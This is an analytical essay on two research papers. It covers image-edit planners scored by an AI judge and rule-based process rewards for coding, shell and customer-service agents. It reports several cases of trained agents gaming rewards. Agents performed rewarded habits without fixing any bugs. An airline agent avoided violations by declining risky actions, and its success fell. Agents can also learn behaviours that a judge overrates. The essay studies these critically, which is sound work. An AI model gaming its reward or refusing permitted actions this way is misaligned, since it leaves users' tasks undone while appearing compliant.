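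Across the six methods, plan and image scores correlate at 0.20 on simple edits and −0.26 on varied edits with the 8B model (calculated from the table). With six points each, neither correlation differs clearly from zero. Many of the gaps between methods are also tiny. For example, standardised training leads standard training in reasoning by 0.02 points on varied edits. The image scores come from 200 test samples, so if individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a gap of about 1 point between two methods could easily be chance. The match on simple edits is therefore weak evidence too.

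The GPT-4o planner, which had no special training, got plan scores between 83.23 and 84.23 across the three settings, higher than any of the small models. But the best small model in each setting produced better images. GPT-4o may write better plans than the image editor can use, or it may favour its own plans when judging.

Mukherjee and colleagues report a correlation above 0.85 between reasoning quality and action quality, and conclude that interpretable planning leads to better outcomes. But the same judge gave both scores after reading the same plan, so a halo effect could have produced the correlation. The correlation also does not involve the images.

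### A specific description of the wrong picture

Specificity was the lowest of the three reasoning scores. The best method in each setting scored 71 to 73 for specificity, compared with 77 to 79 for completeness and 88 to 89 for conciseness. With the 8B model on varied edits, standardised training scored best for reasoning overall, but its specificity score of 71.32 was below the untrained planner's 72.71.

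The published judge prompt includes "unnecessary redundancy" in the plan as part of a score for goal coverage, and redundancy has no separate score. Of the reported reasoning scores, conciseness is the closest to one.

The paper also compares the planners' reasoning directly, and one example contains the kind of invented detail that a specificity score can reward. A user asks for a snowy European church to become the temple of Angkor Wat. The planner with standardised training justifies the change of location by writing, "The modern glass buildings and wet asphalt define this as urban." No such buildings appear in the request or in the planner's own summary, which correctly describes a winter church. The sentence may come from a pattern the model learned on city scenes.

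Mukherjee and colleagues present this example as an improvement because the trained planner uses two tool calls instead of the untrained planner's four. They argue that changing the location to an ancient temple already covers the architecture. That is plausible, and the shorter plan may well be less redundant.

### What people preferred

In the comparison study, two annotators ranked their three favourite images for each of 279 samples. Images from standardised training came first most often (83 of 413 first places), and those from the untrained planner least often (49). If all six methods were equally good and the choices were independent, differences this large would arise about one time in 20. The order of the top four is therefore uncertain, but the results lean towards methods that use the rewards over standard training, which does not. On the varied edits, people chose DPO's images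 most often (23.1%), in line with GPT-4o's image scores.

GPT-4o's scores for single samples predicted human preferences poorly. The main text says the study showed "moderate correlation with automated metrics", but the average rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human rankings was 0.10, which the appendix calls weak. The scores were still of some use, since the method GPT-4o scored highest was also the human favourite 46.9% of the time, well above the 16.7% expected from random choices among six methods. But with a correlation of 0.10, they can't establish which training method is better when the gap is a point or two.

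The paper gives no correlation between judged scores and conventional image metrics, but two of its examples suggest that the Qwen judge used the metrics inconsistently. It marked the tulip field down to 3 partly because the metrics showed a large difference from the original. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that a large difference is expected when the request is to replace the whole scene. When the system turned an Arctic glacier into a desert canyon, the perceptual difference was even larger (0.963 against 0.824), but the judge gave the image 5 and found no visible flaws.

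### Rewarding habits with fixed rules

Noise in the judge could explain some of the gap between good reasoning and good images. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, removed that possibility by scoring an agent's actions with a program, so no model judges the reasoning. The program penalizes rule violations and credits required actions, based only on what the agent did and the state in which it acted.

The rules are meant to address a weakness of group-relative reinforcement learning, a common training method. An agent attempts the same task several times, and the method compares each run's reward with the group's average. It then makes the actions in above-average runs more likely and those in below-average runs less likely. If every run fails, every reward equals the average, so the agent learns nothing from the task.

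Adding a process score restores some differences. If the total reward R is the outcome O plus β times the process score Φ, the variation within a group is:

Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

When all the runs fail, the terms involving O are zero and only β² Var(Φ) remains. Suppose four failed runs have process scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their average is 0.5, so the runs score 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 relative to it, and training favours whatever the tidiest run did. But the group has no successes, so the data can't show whether tidiness helps to solve the task.

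### Tidier work on bugs the agent couldn't fix

Li and Shi tried this with an 8-billion-parameter agent on SWE-smith, a set of bugs in real software projects. The rules rewarded running tests and making edits, and penalised repeating a failed command or editing without testing.

| Behaviour late in training | Outcome reward only | Process reward, run 1 | Process reward, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive actions per episode | 1.5 | 6.5 | 11.4 |
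| Test runs per episode | Far fewer | 7.6 | 12.9 |
| Repeated errors and untested edits | Little change | Near zero | Near zero |
| Bugs fixed | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |

The agent learned nearly everything the rules rewarded but still fixed almost nothing. There was no judge, so judge error can't explain this result. The rules measured the agent's habits correctly, but those habits weren't enough for it to succeed.

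Li and Shi acknowledge that edits and tests increased partly because they were rewarded. They regard the fall in repeated errors and untested edits as better evidence, since neither earns credit. But both are penalized, so the fall is just as much a direct result of the reward. Neither change shows that the agent understood the bugs any better. An agent that changed lines at random and ran the tests after each change would also look disciplined under these rules.

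### Would the habits help a stronger model?

Li and Shi reply that an 8B model is too weak for these bugs, and that better habits are "a plausible precursor to success at capability". The experiment can't rule this out, because a model that can't find a bug under any reward will have a success rate of zero whether or not testing is a good habit. Their other experiments give the idea mixed support.

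| Task | What the rules rewarded or penalised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands (TerminalBench), 4B | Penalised destructive commands | Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode; success was 9.7% against 12.2% with the outcome reward alone, within the noise |
| Chains of file operations, 4B | Penalised overwriting unread files and submitting untested changes; rewarded required steps | Reached the target success rate several times faster |
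| Theorem proving, 4B | Rewarded each verified reduction in what remained to prove | Reached 90% success in 4.4 training iterations instead of 7.0; both versions ended at 100% |
| Airline customer service, 4B | Penalised changes to tickets or payments that the policy rules out | Training reward rose to 0.35, against 0.50 with the outcome reward alone |

The file operations are the best evidence for Li and Shi. The rules cover habits similar to those in the bug-fixing experiment, and the untrained model already succeeded about 8% of the time, so it had some successes to build on. But the file operations mostly required following the right procedure, while fixing a bug also requires working out what is wrong, which a model can't learn from rules about running tests.

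Theorem proving doesn't test habits, because its reward measures progress towards the result. The gain was in speed, not in final success. When Li and Shi used a larger model with 30 billion parameters, three of the five runs with only the outcome reward became unstable, while all five with the progress reward stayed stable.

The airline tasks are evidence against the reply. The 4B model could learn them from outcomes, but the rules didn't improve its average result, and generic rules made it worse. Under a rule to confirm before taking risky actions, the agent avoided violations by not taking those actions, and its success fell sharply. The remaining difficulty was choosing which permitted change the customer wanted, which good procedure doesn't determine.

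The shell tasks show that a process reward can be worthwhile even if success doesn't rise, because developers want fewer deleted databases. To test whether the habits also lead to better solutions, Li and Shi would need to repeat the bug-fixing experiment with a model that already fixes some of the bugs. They haven't published such a test.

### Using the agent as its own judge

Li and Shi also tried replacing the rules with a judge, using the same small model as the agent. On the airline tasks, the judge was fairly good at recognising failed runs that had broken no rule, with an F1 of 0.63, compared with 0.23 for the rules. But when they used its verdicts as the training reward, the agent's reward fell from 0.01 to zero, so guiding training was evidently harder than spotting failures in finished runs.

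On a set of consumer-service tasks, the judge caught every violation and only 6% of its flags were wrong. But training on its verdicts left the agent with 0.94 violations per episode and no successes. Training on the rules themselves brought violations down to 0.38 and success up to 33%. Li and Shi blame the judge's false alarms rather than changes in the judge during training, because a frozen copy of the judge failed in the same way.

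The comparison is less decisive than the paper suggests. It reports that the rule worked in all three runs, but the published spread implies that only one run learned the task and that another had about one violation per episode, no better than with the judge. The judges also had only 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and a stronger, separate model might do better.

The image planner learned from a fixed set of trajectories that the judge had already graded, which is another reason to expect judged rewards to be safer there than in Li and Shi's experiments. The planner could pick up behaviors the judge overrated, but only those already in the data. An agent that keeps producing new runs for a judge to score can discover new behaviors that the judge overrates.
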